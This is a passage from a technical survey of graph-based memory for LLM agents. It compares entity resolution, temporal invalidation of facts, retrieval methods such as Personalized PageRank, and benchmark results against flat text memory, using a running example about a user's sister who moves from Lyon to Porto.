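When two people are wrongly merged into one node, its edges no longer show which original node they belonged to. To separate the two people, someone has to decide again which of them each edge concerns. Provenance links can lead back to the original messages, but a message that mentions only "Ana" may not show which person it means. Errors also accumulate after a false merge, because the system keeps adding facts about both people to the shared node. Repairing a missed merge, by contrast, takes one decision, after which a program can move the edges.

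A missed merge can still produce a wrong answer. If the user asks in October where the sister lives, a search that starts from her node returns Lyon, because the Porto edge is attached to another node that isn't linked to the word "sister". Rusu and colleagues are right about which error is harder to repair, but redundant nodes can cause errors in a memory whose facts change.

Some designs keep merges reversible. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for combining the memories of several agents, does this for duplicate statements. In its example, one agent has stored a rule about keeping customer data for seven years, and another supplies a paraphrase. The system keeps the paraphrase, marks it as deprecated and links it to the original, so a search returns one statement but an auditor can still find both. H-Mem can add an edge that helps a search pass between two nodes without treating them as the same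 entity.

Zheng and colleagues found that merging nodes often gave better answers than joining them with a "synonym" edge. They attribute this to synonym edges leaving redundancy in the graph and adding steps to a search.

### Why a graph needs entity resolution at all

Zheng and colleagues argue that a graph's whole advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from entity resolution. Suppose a program divides a collection into M passages, and a model extracts a set of triples from each. Without entity resolution, each passage produces its own nodes, even where two passages use the same name. No edge then connects entities from different passages, so the graph consists of at least M separate pieces.

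A search can rank these pieces by their relevance to a question Q, but it can't move from one to another. It returns

Ret(Q, G) = ⋃ {T_m : rel(Q, T_m) > τ}

where rel is the relevance score and τ a cut-off. Ordinary retrieval does much the same with whole passages. Zheng and colleagues conclude that, without entity resolution, retrieval from a graph reduces to ordinary retrieval.

The argument assumes that both systems put the retrieved material into the prompt and generate answers in the same way, that the ordinary system ranks passages by relevance, and that the graph system matches entities in the question to triples or parts of the graph. The paper presents the result as a proposition, but its appendix describes the proof as only "an intuitive argument".

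The claim that the two systems retrieve equivalent information is a weak point, because T_m omits whatever the model did not extract from c_m. A graph without entity resolution would therefore probably do worse than stored text. The argument also assumes that nothing else connects the passages. In a personal memory, every message from the user attaches to the same speaker node, so the graph is connected from the start. But that connection hardly narrows a search, since it leads to everything the user has mentioned.

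In the running example, finding where the user's sister lives now requires the word "sister" from the March record and the city from the September record. Only a shared Ana node connects the two.

Zheng and colleagues tested their approach by merging entities until each graph had 40% fewer and removing triples that a model rated implausible. A language model then compared answers based on the original and cleaned graphs. Across four retrieval methods and four collections, answers based on the cleaned graphs won 50% to 58.4% of the overall comparisons. Merging entities at random did worse than either cleaning step alone.

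These results are little evidence of how merging affects an agent's memory of people. The judge rated how comprehensive, diverse and helpful the answers were, not whether they were correct. In one example, the program merged naive Bayes and support vector machines into "Decision Tree", although these are three different classification methods. Two of the collections could lose 70% of their entities without a clear drop in the ratings. After such merging, an agent may still answer a broad question about machine learning well, but it would not reliably answer a question about one particular Ana.

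The filter for implausible triples also made an identity error. It gave a low score to a triple about Michael Scott, a defendant in a lawsuit by the US securities regulator, because the model mistook him for the character in the television series *The Office*. A model that checks private facts against general knowledge could make the same mistake about anyone with a famous name.

### Repeated and conflicting facts

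Once the system has matched the entities, it compares the facts. Zep looks for duplicates only among edges between the same two entities, which saves work and prevents it from combining similar facts about different people. If the user mentions again that Ana lives in Lyon, a model should recognise the duplicate even if the wording differs. H-Mem adds the new message to the existing edge as further evidence. Neither method works if the system has mistakenly created a second node for Ana, because that node has no edge to Lyon to match.

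*PlugMem* (2026) has a model combine two related facts into one statement and decide whether to deactivate the originals. On a sample from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts, merging made the store more compact, and scores changed no more than they normally do between runs.

Contradictions are harder to detect because they depend on the relation. A person usually has one main home, so Porto replaces Lyon, but the same person can have several siblings or speak several languages. Zep has a model compare each new edge with similar existing ones and judge whether they conflict. That judgement can be debatable. In an example from the *Facts* page of Zep's documentation, Kendra loves Adidas shoes until her pair breaks, then says she prefers Puma. Zep tries to invalidate the fact that she loves Adidas, although her anger about the broken pair may pass.

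### Two timelines for one fact

When Zep finds a contradiction, it keeps the old edge and fills in two end dates: when the fact stopped being true in the world, and when the database marked the edge as outdated. If Zep matches the September message to the right node, the edge (Ana, lives in, Lyon) changes as follows.

| Timestamp | Meaning | After 3 March | After 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid_at | when the fact became true | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026 |
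| invalid_at | when the fact stopped being true | empty | 26 August 2026 |
| created_at | when Zep stored the fact | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| expired_at | when Zep retired the fact | empty | 2 September 2026 |

The model first extracts (Ana, lives in, Porto). If it reads "last week" as seven days before the message, the new fact starts on 26 August. A model then finds that this contradicts the Lyon edge and that the two periods overlap. Zep closes the older edge at the moment the new one begins:

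invalid_at(Lyon) = valid_at(Porto)

The agent can use the first pair of dates to work out that Ana lived in Porto on 28 August. The second pair shows that the graph still had her in Lyon that day. If the assistant suggested that day that the user visit Ana in Lyon, a developer can see that the graph hadn't yet been updated and needn't look for a fault in the search.

Zep also rewrites the sentence on the retired edge. In an example from *Beyond Static Graphs*, a post by Zep's engineers, it changes a sentence about Maria's job as a junior manager to say that she had the job before her promotion. The sentence about Ana might become "Ana lived in Lyon until she moved back to Porto." This helps a model that retrieves only the old edge, but anyone who wants the original wording has to go back to the message.

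The September message doesn't mention Ana's hospital job, and Zep's dating prompt forbids the model to infer dates from related events, so the job edge probably stays open. The assistant could then correctly place Ana in Porto but still record her as working at a hospital in Lyon.

Zep's closing rule also handles changes better than corrections. Suppose the user writes on 5 March, "I got that wrong, Ana lives in Lille." Under the present-tense rule, the Lille edge starts on 5 March, so the graph records a stay in Lyon from 1 February to 5 March that never happened. Zep can correct a date, as in its example of someone who first says they bought a phone in July and then says August. But here the place was wrong, and the system would have to detect that the earlier statement was never true.

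A developer can repair such a record by deleting the edge or editing its dates. Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes* describes how to clear both real-world dates. Doing so would also restore a fact that the system had wrongly marked as past. According to Zep's documentation, the dates record only what the system inferred from its sources and do not establish that a fact is true.

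### When old news arrives late

People don't always report events in the order they happened. Suppose the user mentions in October 2026 that Ana moved to Madrid in 2023 for her training. The model might extract (Ana, lives in, Madrid), with a start date of 1 January 2023 and no end date. This edge overlaps with the Porto edge, which also has no end date.

Rasmussen and colleagues write that their system "consistently prioritizes new information" when it decides which edge to invalidate, meaning the information it received most recently. If the system applied that rule here, Madrid would replace Porto as Ana's current home. The closing rule would then end the Porto edge on 1 January 2023, more than three years before it began.

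The engineers' post describes a safer method. In its example, a user named Josh says that he divorced Jane last month and, in a later message, that he married her in August 2005. The system detects a conflict, sorts the two facts by when they became true, and retires the marriage because it happened first. Under this rule, the system would retire Madrid and keep Porto as the current home. The paper and the post may describe different versions of the software, so a developer would have to test which rule applies.

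The Madrid edge also needs the right end date. It should end when Ana's next recorded home begins, which isn't necessarily her current one. If K(e) is the set of edges that contradict an edge e, a consistent timeline requires

invalid_at(e) = min {valid_at(e′) : e′ ∈ K(e), valid_at(e′) > valid_at(e)}

Ana's next home after Madrid in the graph is Lyon, so the Madrid edge should end on 1 February 2026. If the program compared Madrid only with Porto, the graph would show Ana living in Madrid and Lyon at the same time for almost seven months.

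Even this rule depends on correct dates. Suppose that in October the user pastes in an email from June containing the sentence "Ana lives in Lyon." The present-tense rule gives this fact an October start date, so it looks newer than the Porto record on both timelines. A developer who loads the email separately can supply its June date as the reference time. When the email is pasted into a chat message, the model has to detect that it is old.

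Rusu and colleagues' system can make the opposite error. When facts have no explicit confidence scores, it sometimes keeps an earlier value and ignores a later one. They identify this as one reason for its weak results on knowledge-update questions, and suggest keeping the latest value for suitable facts, such as numbers. That would correct the handling of the September message but make the October message about Madrid riskier.

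### Overwriting, invalidating or keeping everything

Overwriting leaves only the current value to search, while invalidation also keeps earlier values. A third approach, accumulation, adds the new statement beside the old one, so the choice between them depends on the search and the model that writes the answer.

| | Overwriting | Invalidation | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store after September | Porto | Lyon, ended; Porto, current | both statements, with their dates |
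| Where does Ana live now? | read the only value | read the open edge | compare the statements |
| Where did she live in June? | lost | Lyon | work it out from the statements |
| If the new message was wrong | the correct fact is gone | someone can reopen the old edge | both remain, and the model may choose wrongly |

Some systems still overwrite old records. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph system that checks for conflicts whenever it saves something, warns of any it finds, and may update or delete the older record. The system in *Memanto* (2026) instead presents the conflict to the agent. If a project deadline changes from 15 April to 1 May, the agent can replace the old memory, retain it, or keep both and flag them for human review. This suits cases where the agent can ask someone, but in a conversation it would mean interrupting the user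 to ask, for example, which of two people named Ana has moved.

### Mem0's change of method

Mem0 has used all three approaches. In the 2025 text version, a model extracted facts from each pair of messages and compared each fact with the ten most similar memories before choosing whether to add a memory, update or delete an existing one, or do nothing. *Mem0* explains that the graph version, which used invalidation, embedded the two entities of each new triple and reused any existing node whose similarity exceeded a threshold.

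An update could lose information under the published algorithm for the text version. The algorithm replaces a memory only if the new fact contains more information, even though the more detailed fact isn't always the more recent one. Its delete branch removes the contradicted memory but has no step to add the new fact. Followed literally, the algorithm would respond to the September message by erasing Lyon without recording Porto. The working software presumably added the new fact separately, but the model still had to get two decisions right.

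In April 2026 Mem0 removed updating and deleting from this process. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives several reasons. Comparing new facts with old ones required a slow second model call. Overwriting sometimes erased important details, and deleting sometimes removed facts the agent later needed. The company argues that if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, an assistant should know about both cities so it can understand "your old neighborhood". It also argues that the model extracts better memories when it doesn't have to reconcile them with the existing store.

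Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide describes the new procedure. The system retrieves ten related memories, and a single model call extracts only the new facts. A program then computes a hash of each fact (a short code derived from its exact text) and drops any fact whose hash is already present. "Ana lives in Lyon" and "Ana's home is in Lyon" have different hashes, so only the model can detect the repetition. Mem0 reports that extraction typically takes about one second, down from two.

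Mem0 removed its graph option in the same redesign. Previously, developers could connect an external graph database, and searches returned a list of relations. Now the system extracts names and key phrases from each memory, stores them in a separate index and links memories that share one. On its *Graph Memory* page, Mem0 still calls this a graph but makes clear that the system stores no labelled relations, such as who manages whom. Without triples, it is no longer a memory graph in the sense used here. The company presents the change as a simplification because developers no longer have to run a graph database. In its 2025 paper, the graph version's overall accuracy was only about 2% higher than the text version's, and it stored roughly twice as much text.

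The system must still perform entity resolution, deciding whether two mentions belong to the same index entry. A June 2026 release of Mem0 changed this step to look for exact matches before similar meanings. Two people named Ana could easily end up sharing an entry. This would do less damage than in a graph of triples, because "Ana from accounting sent me the budget" is kept as its own sentence, and a model can still use it to identify which Ana is meant.

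Mem0 reports that the redesign raised its LoCoMo score from 71.4 to 92.5 and its LongMemEval score from 67.8 to 94.4, but its *Platform* migration guide lists the new scores as 91.6 and 93.4. The higher figures come from Mem0's paid service, which includes optimisations that the open-source version lacks.

These scores can't show that adding beats updating, because Mem0 also began to store facts from the assistant's own messages and to combine three kinds of search. The biggest gain on LongMemEval was on questions about what the assistant had said, from 46.4 to 98.2, which Mem0 attributes to storing the assistant's facts. On knowledge-update questions, which test changes such as Ana's move more directly, the score rose from 79.5 to 93.6.

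The company's results on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens, show that accumulation handles contradictions poorly. On questions that require resolving one, Mem0 scored 35.7 at one million tokens, its lowest score in any category at that length, and 32.5 at ten million. The company gives no BEAM scores for its old method, updating, which might have done no better. *Memanto* cites another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, on which every method failed when a conflict involved several linked facts.

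### How the store grows

Suppose the user mentions Ana's home m times over the years, during which she lives in k successive places. Overwriting leaves one record. Invalidation leaves k edges if the system recognises every repeat. Accumulation leaves between k and m records, depending on how many repeats the model recognises. If Ana keeps moving at a steady rate, the number of edges under invalidation grows in proportion to time, even though only one is current.

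Mem0 tells customers in its platform guide that "your memory count will grow rather than plateau", and it advises anyone with a limit on the number of memories to set expiry dates or clean up the store periodically.

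## Retrieving from the graph, and how it compares with stored text

Suppose the user asks in October 2026, "Does my sister still live in France?" The September message about Porto contains neither "sister" nor "France", so a flat memory may rank it low. A graph search can still reach the move through Ana's node.

### From a question to a list of facts

Rasmussen and colleagues describe Zep's retrieval as three functions that run in turn: a search φ, a reranking ρ and a construction χ. For a question q, the answering model receives the text

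f(q) = χ(ρ(φ(q)))

The search uses three methods. The first compares the question's embedding with embeddings of stored facts and entity names. The second, BM25, is a standard word-search formula that gives rare words more weight. The third, breadth-first search, can start from the other two methods' results or from the latest messages. It collects everything one edge away, then everything two edges away. Here, "sister" matches the fact that Ana is the user's sister. From Ana, one step of breadth-first search reaches her home in Porto, her former home in Lyon and her hospital job.

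Reranking merges the lists and puts the best items first. Reciprocal rank fusion, a simple method, scores each item as Σ 1/(k + rᵢ), where rᵢ is its place in list i and k is a constant. With the usual k of 60, an item in second place on all three lists scores higher than one that appears only at the top of a single list. Zep can also favour facts that come up often in the conversation, or nodes close to a chosen node. The option that needs the most computation is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question together with each candidate and scores the candidate's relevance.

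The construction step turns the search results into text. Zep writes out each fact with its dates, and each entity's name with its summary. For this question, the model might receive text saying that Ana has lived in Porto since 26 August 2026 and that she lived in Lyon from 1 February until then. The model receives only text, so the graph can improve the answer only by changing which text is included or by adding details such as dates.

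Rusu and colleagues use a simpler search. A model lists the entities in the question, and a program finds the five nodes with the most similar embeddings, ignoring any with a cosine similarity below 0.75. The program then follows edges for up to two steps and stops at 15 nodes.

Menschikov, Evseev and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalAI*, compared more elaborate ways of following edges. One finds the shortest paths between the question's entities. Another, called WaterCircles, spreads out from each entity and favours triples where the paths meet. Beam search extends several paths at once and keeps those most relevant to the question. It was part of most of their best configurations, but it averaged 6.6 minutes per question, compared with 18 seconds for WaterCircles. Their embedding database caused part of the delay, since they later found one six times faster.

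### Personalized PageRank

A breadth-first search treats every neighbour alike. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, instead rank nodes with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Their system extracts entities from the question and matches each to the closest node in the graph. These nodes are the seeds. The algorithm then computes a score for every node, satisfying

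p = 0.5v + 0.5Wp

Here p is the list of scores and v is the starting distribution, which divides a total of 1 among the seeds. W passes each node's score to its neighbours in equal parts. In each round, half the total score moves along the edges and the other half returns to the seeds, so nodes far from the seeds get low scores.

Suppose the user has mentioned in four separate messages that Ana lives in Lyon, Ana works in a hospital, Paul lives in Lyon, and Rosa works in a hospital. The user now asks, "Who do I know in Lyon who works in a hospital?" The seeds are Lyon and hospital, and each starts with 0.5.

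| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Hospital | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Ana | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Paul | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Rosa | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 |

In the first round, Lyon sends a quarter of its score to Ana and a quarter to Paul, and the hospital sends a quarter of its score to Ana and a quarter to Rosa. Ana ends with twice the score of Paul or Rosa because she receives a share from both seeds.

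HippoRAG then scores each passage by adding up the scores of the nodes it mentions. The two messages about Ana get 0.167 + 0.333 = 0.50 each, and the other two get 0.42. A flat search gives little basis for ranking the messages about Ana higher, since each of the four matches half of the question.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, where each question needs several passages. On average, HippoRAG found 72.9% of the needed passages among its top five. It found 56.2% when it scored only the seeds, and 59.2% when it also gave some weight to their direct neighbours. Among the top two passages, however, adding neighbours lowered the figure from 50.7% to 42.2%. Following edges can therefore make retrieval worse without a good way to rank the results.

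### Nodes with too many neighbours

Suppose the user later mentions 98 more people who live in Lyon. Lyon now has 100 neighbours and passes each of them only a hundredth of what it sends out. Ana's final score is 0.079 and Rosa's is 0.077, although Rosa has no connection to Lyon. Ana's score was double Rosa's in the small graph and is now only about 2% higher.

In a personal memory, the user's own node is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose it has 2,000 edges. A breadth-first search from Ana reaches the user in one step and all the user's other neighbours in the second. If the search is limited to 15 nodes, it can return Ana, the user, Porto, Lyon, the hospital and ten more. If the program takes those ten from the user's neighbours in no particular order, each neighbour has about a 1 in 200 chance of being included. Most of the retrieved nodes will have nothing to do with the question.

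Rusu and colleagues stop at two steps partly for this reason. Most of the nodes they inspected three or more steps away were connected to the starting node only through a hub, a node with very many edges. But two steps are enough to pass through the user's node.

HippoRAG reduces the problem by dividing each seed's starting weight by the number of passages that mention it. In the larger example, 100 passages mention Lyon and two mention a hospital, so the hospital gets 98% of the starting weight. This pushes the other 99 residents of Lyon far down the ranking but leaves Ana and Rosa practically tied. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (Sun, 2026) makes a milder correction by dividing an entity's score by log(1 + d), where d is its number of edges. The divisor for an entity with 2,000 edges is about 5.5 times the divisor for one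 with three.

Answers seem to get worse as the graph grows. When Rusu and colleagues put the histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions into one graph for their pruning experiment, judged correctness fell from 0.454 to 0.300. They attribute this to interference between conversations. They didn't test a flat memory of the same size, so we can't tell whether its score would have fallen as much.

### Two tests on LongMemEval

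Rasmussen and colleagues gave GPT-4o either the full history, about 115,000 tokens, or about 1,600 tokens of facts and entity summaries from Zep. The model answered 60.2% of the questions correctly with the full history and 71.2% with Zep, and the typical response time fell from 28.9 to 2.6 seconds. The company advertises the relative improvement of 18.5%, which is 11 percentage points in absolute terms.

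This comparison doesn't show that a graph beats a flat memory, because the baseline had no retrieval. A flat memory would also have cut the input to a few passages. In a second test, with conversations of only 60 messages, GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.4% with the full text and 94.8% with Zep. Much of Zep's advantage on LongMemEval may therefore come from giving the model a much shorter input.

In August 2026, Rusu and colleagues published a direct comparison of graph memory and flat memory. For each question, they built a new graph from its history and stored the same turns as plain text. The flat memory returned the five turns most similar to the question, while the graph search started from five nodes. GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph, then wrote and judged the answers for both systems. Judged correctness was 0.454 for the graph and 0.536 for the flat memory, and the 95% confidence interval for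 the gap was 0.034 to 0.128.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. Zep's figures are for GPT-4o.

| Question type | Questions | Full history | Zep | Flat memory | Graph of Rusu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's statements | 70 | 81.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| Assistant's statements | 56 | 94.6 | 80.4 | 91.1 | 60.7 |
| Preferences | 30 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
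| Several sessions | 133 | 44.3 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 39.8 |
| Changed facts | 78 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 59.0 | 51.3 |
| Dates and intervals | 133 | 45.1 | 62.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| All | 500 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |

Both graphs did worse than text on questions about what the assistant had said. Zep scored 80.4% (45 correct answers), compared with 94.6% (53) for text. In the other study, the graph's correctness was 0.607 (34 answers) and the flat memory's was 0.911 (51). That difference of 17 answers is a large part of the flat memory's overall lead of 41. The likely cause is that extraction loses the original wording. Zep keeps the original messages, but in this test it returned only facts and summaries, so the model couldn't read what the assistant had written.

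Rusu and colleagues' graph did better only on questions about dates and intervals, with 39 correct answers against 37, a difference too small to mean much. Zep's larger gain on these questions was measured against the full history, so it doesn't show that a graph handles dates better than a flat memory.

Rusu and colleagues caution that they tested one small extraction model on one benchmark, and that their results describe their own system, not graph memories in general. The small model can't fully explain their results, though, because Zep also built its graph with GPT-4o-mini and scored 63.8% with the same model writing the answers. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But Zep calls the model several times per message, stores a full sentence on each edge and retrieves more items, and these differences probably matter.

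The retrieval budgets also weren't quite equal. Five starting nodes match five turns in number, but a single assistant reply can be longer than the descriptions of 15 nodes. The flat memory may have done better partly because it gave the model more text to read.

### The extraction model and the baseline

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested how the extraction model affects retrieval by changing only that model in HippoRAG. HippoRAG found 72.9% of the needed passages with GPT-3.5, 72.5% with Llama-3.1-70B, 67.8% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and 58.4% with REBEL, an older program built for extraction. Sun found hardly any difference between using GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash to extract entities from conversations. A weak extraction model can clearly hurt retrieval, but beyond a certain quality, a better one may add little.

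Menschikov and colleagues found a larger gap between models on HotpotQA, where their best score was 0.19 with a small DeepSeek model and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini. But the same model built the graph and wrote the answers, so the gap can't be attributed to extraction alone. Each score is also the best of 22 configurations tested on the same 100 questions, so it is somewhat inflated.

Whether graph retrieval beats text search can depend on the text retriever used for comparison. In 2024, HippoRAG retrieved 51.9% of the needed passages on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, while ColBERTv2, a text retriever, retrieved 49.2%. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *From RAG to Memory* with a newer embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. Searching the text directly with this model retrieved 69.7%, while HippoRAG with the same embeddings retrieved 53.2%.

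They also compared the answers using F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. All the graph systems used the same extraction and embedding models.

| System | Simple questions (NaturalQuestions) | Linked entities (2Wiki) | Combined facts (MuSiQue) | Whole novels (NarrativeQA) | Average of seven sets |
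|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, NV-Embed-v2 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 45.7 | 25.7 | 57.0 |
| GraphRAG | 46.9 | 58.6 | 38.5 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
| HippoRAG | 55.3 | 71.8 | 35.1 | 16.3 | 53.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 25.9 | 59.8 |

HippoRAG beat text search by ten points on 2Wiki, whose questions mostly lead from one named entity to another, such as from a person to their birthplace and then to its county. It did worse than text search on simple questions and novels, where reducing a passage to names and short phrases removes too much of its context.

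HippoRAG 2 stores each passage in the graph as a node with edges to the entities it mentions. The system compares the question with whole triples, not just names, and a language model discards irrelevant triples before PageRank runs. The answering model reads the original passages, so the triples serve only to find text. The full system found 87.1% of the needed passages on the questions that combine facts. This fell to 81.0% without passage nodes, and to 74.6% when the system matched names instead of triples.

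### The same text with and without links

Sun tested whether links between stored texts help, keeping almost everything else the same. Sun's graph has a node for each turn in the ten LoCoMo conversations, containing the turn's original text. Each entity also has a node, linked to every turn that mentions it, and each turn is linked to the ones before and after it. The graph has no labelled relations, so the test doesn't show whether triples help. In both conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 25 turns, and the embeddings and prompts were identical.

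With the links, the search found 84.5% of the annotated evidence, up from 79.7%. The gain persisted when the search returned 5, 10 or 50 turns. But the answers' F1 score rose only from 42.1 to 42.6, which could easily be chance.

The flat results help explain why. When the flat search returned 50 turns instead of 10, the share of evidence it found rose from 68.9% to 86.7%, but F1 rose only from 41.8 to 42.1. This model evidently made little use of extra evidence from any source. The flat search with 50 turns also found more evidence than the graph did with 25, so returning more text is another way to find more evidence.

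F1 is also a crude measure. The system once scored 0.429 for a wrong, wordy answer to the question of how long Mel and her husband had been married. It scored only 0.364 when it correctly answered "5 years" after the search followed a link to the neighbouring turn.

The graph search still relied mostly on embeddings. When Sun removed the comparison of embeddings from the search, the share of evidence found fell by 17.5 points. It fell by 4.8 points without the entity scores, and by 1.7 without the links between neighbouring turns.

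### Lists, absences and replaced decisions

Some questions require checking every record of a certain kind. For example, a list of the user's friends who moved this year is incomplete if it omits one. A search that returns k records can find at most k/m of an answer that consists of m records, so ten results can cover only about 8% of an answer with 122 items. A ranked search also cannot show that something is absent, because it returns the most similar records whether or not any of them answers the question.

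Adam (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents*, tested such questions on a memory of design decisions, constraints and lessons from a software project. The memory uses a fixed vocabulary of 20 classes and 51 properties. Each record has a type and a status, and may link to the decision it replaced. An agent can ask, for example, for accepted decisions with no recorded reason, and the program checks every decision. Adam loaded the documentation of CodeGraph, an open-source tool, as 835 records. He compared this memory with Mem0, which extracted 553 memories from the same documentation, and with an agent that searched the documents directly.

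| Question | Graph | Mem0 | Searching the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lists | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Absences | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Which decision replaced which | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

To check whether the graph simply contained better information, Adam converted the graph's records to text and searched them with BM25. The overlap with the correct set of records, again measured as F1, was 0.90 for the graph and 0.34 for the text. On a private project, the scores were 0.94 and 0.25. The graph's advantage therefore comes from how the agent can query the records, not just from what they contain.

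On ordinary questions about relevant records, the two systems were about equal. The graph covered 82% of the expected content, and Mem0 covered between 67% and 90%. The graph's lead stayed about the same between 50 and 634 records, though Adam had expected it to widen as the store grew. When the developers had reversed a decision, the graph gave the current one in all 40 trials. Mem0 did equally well on the one reversal it was tested on. The graph's content as plain text gave the current decision in only 1 of 13 trials on a case where the old record matched the question better than the new one.

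Adam works for Trivyn, the company that makes the system, and reports that a grading error nearly put a false 20-point win into its evaluation. The tests don't show that these questions need a graph, because Adam didn't test an ordinary database table, which could answer many of them with columns for type, status and replacement. The list can also include only what the store contains, so if extraction missed a friend's move, the query would leave it out without warning. Adam notes that when the agent doesn't record types and links properly, the graph does no better than free text.

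### Choosing among several stores

Some systems store the same history in several forms. *MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these forms on AMA-Bench, a benchmark of 2,496 questions about 208 long logs of agents browsing the web, writing software or playing games. Qwen3-32B answered the questions using one form at a time, all five, or a selection of them.

| What the model read | Tokens per question | Correct |
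|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 800 | 32.7% |
| Embedding search over single steps | 3,500 | 46.6% |
| Word search over longer stretches of the log | 10,500 | 48.2% |
| Steps found by their position in time | 2,800 | 51.4% |
| Summary | 5,700 | 57.7% |
| All five | 18,700 | 63.7% |
| A learned selection | 11,000 | 65.1% |

The graph did worst by far, but it also supplied the least text. It returned at most eight main relations, each with up to four related ones, and none of the original log. Its triples came from HippoRAG 2, which Zhao and colleagues also tested in full. The full system returned the log passages that its graph search found and scored 46.6%, matching but not beating the embedding search. Much of the graph's poor result therefore seems to come from what the graph version returned, not from the triples.

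The learned selection chooses which stores to read for each question, using 2.8 on average. It used 41% fewer tokens than reading all five and scored 1.4 points higher, though that gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. When it could choose only one store per question, it scored 57.0%, slightly below always reading the summary. One of the rules it learned added the graph to the summary and the time-based store for questions about relations and causes. A graph may therefore be a useful supplement even though it performs poorly alone.

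The results also depend on the answering model. Reading the log directly scored 52.6% with Qwen3-32B, which has a window of only 32,768 tokens, and 62.5% with Gemma-4-31B. With the same change of model, the embedding search fell from 46.6% to 44.2% and HippoRAG 2 rose from 46.6% to 48.2%. The full history is a much stronger baseline when the model handles long inputs well, so Zep's 11-point lead over it, measured with GPT-4o, might well be smaller with a current model.

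### When a graph is worth keeping

A graph helps most with questions that depend on the records' structure, such as which friends have moved this year or which decision replaced another. It can also help when the answer is several links away and the question names only the first entity, as on 2Wiki. Stored text is better for recalling the assistant's exact recommendation or the steps of a recipe. A good text search is usually enough to find a single fact that the user mentioned in plain words. Mem0's scores on HaluMem are consistent with this, since they are nearly equal with and without its graph, and so is Mem0's decision to drop labelled relations.

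None of these experiments compares triples with text under fully equal conditions. Sun held the text and the reading budget fixed but used no triples. Adam kept the content the same, but used software records and made the comparison against a ranked search. The closest test on personal conversation is by Rusu and colleagues, and flat memory did better in it. Until someone repeats that test with a stronger extraction model and equal amounts of text, a developer has little reason to replace stored messages with triples.

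Keeping both the graph and the stored text is safer but takes more tokens. In Sun's experiment, extracting entities from 5,882 turns took about 4.2 million tokens, while computing the embeddings, which a flat memory also needs, took 0.2 million. Each new question then needed a model call to find its entities, which used about 660 tokens on top of the 1,400 for the answer. At GPT-3.5 prices, the whole experiment, including nearly 2,000 answers, cost $4.67. Zep's extraction would cost more because it makes many calls per message. Little storage was needed, with 22 megabytes for the graphs and 30 for the embeddings.

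## Deleting records by age, use and connections

Improving search is a better reason to delete records than saving disk space, since the graphs of ten long conversations take up only 22 megabytes. A search returns only a few records, so each record is less likely to be returned when the store is larger. Some developers therefore have a program periodically score every record and delete those with the lowest scores. The score usually depends on a record's age, how often the agent has used it and how many other records it connects to.

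### Where growth comes from

Every new person, place or object adds a node, and every new fact adds an edge. When Rusu and colleagues put the histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions into one graph, it had 27,021 nodes and 46,538 edges, or about 54 nodes and 93 edges per question. Their program had merged the duplicates it recognised, but each one it missed remained as an extra node. Superseded facts also stay in the graph if the system marks them as invalid instead of deleting them. Summaries add text unless the program deletes the records they cover.

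Embeddings usually take the most space. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, according to *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents. The sentence "Ana lives in Lyon" takes 17 bytes. Rusu and colleagues' graph takes about 16 kilobytes per node, probably because they save the embeddings as text in a JSON file. Still, at 3 kilobytes each, a million embeddings take only 3 gigabytes.

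Computation grows too, in proportion to the number of nodes, because Rusu and colleagues' program may have to compare a new entity with every stored embedding. Comparing one entity with 27,021 nodes takes about 21 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in a fraction of a second. They point out that an approximate index would reduce this work substantially.

A memory may still keep growing when the model is allowed to delete records. *MINTEval* (2026) tested Mem-α, a memory system that can insert, update and delete records, on long histories full of interfering information. Mem-α seldom deleted anything, so outdated and conflicting records piled up.

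### Why a larger store can give worse answers

Correctness in Rusu and colleagues' graph fell by a third when they merged all the histories. The drop could have come from the graph's larger size, from interference between similar records, or both. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. They took 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a traveller's preference or plan had changed. They kept the question, the correct answer and the record containing it fixed, and varied the other records in the store.

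Adding harmless records had limited effects, but the agent became much less likely to adopt the new value when the added records repeated the old value or gave a conflicting one for the same detail. The search returned only three records, and one set of tests added as many as eight. So in the running example, a few old remarks that Ana lives in Lyon could keep the single message about Porto out of the results. In other cases, the search returned the right record, but the model used a competing one.

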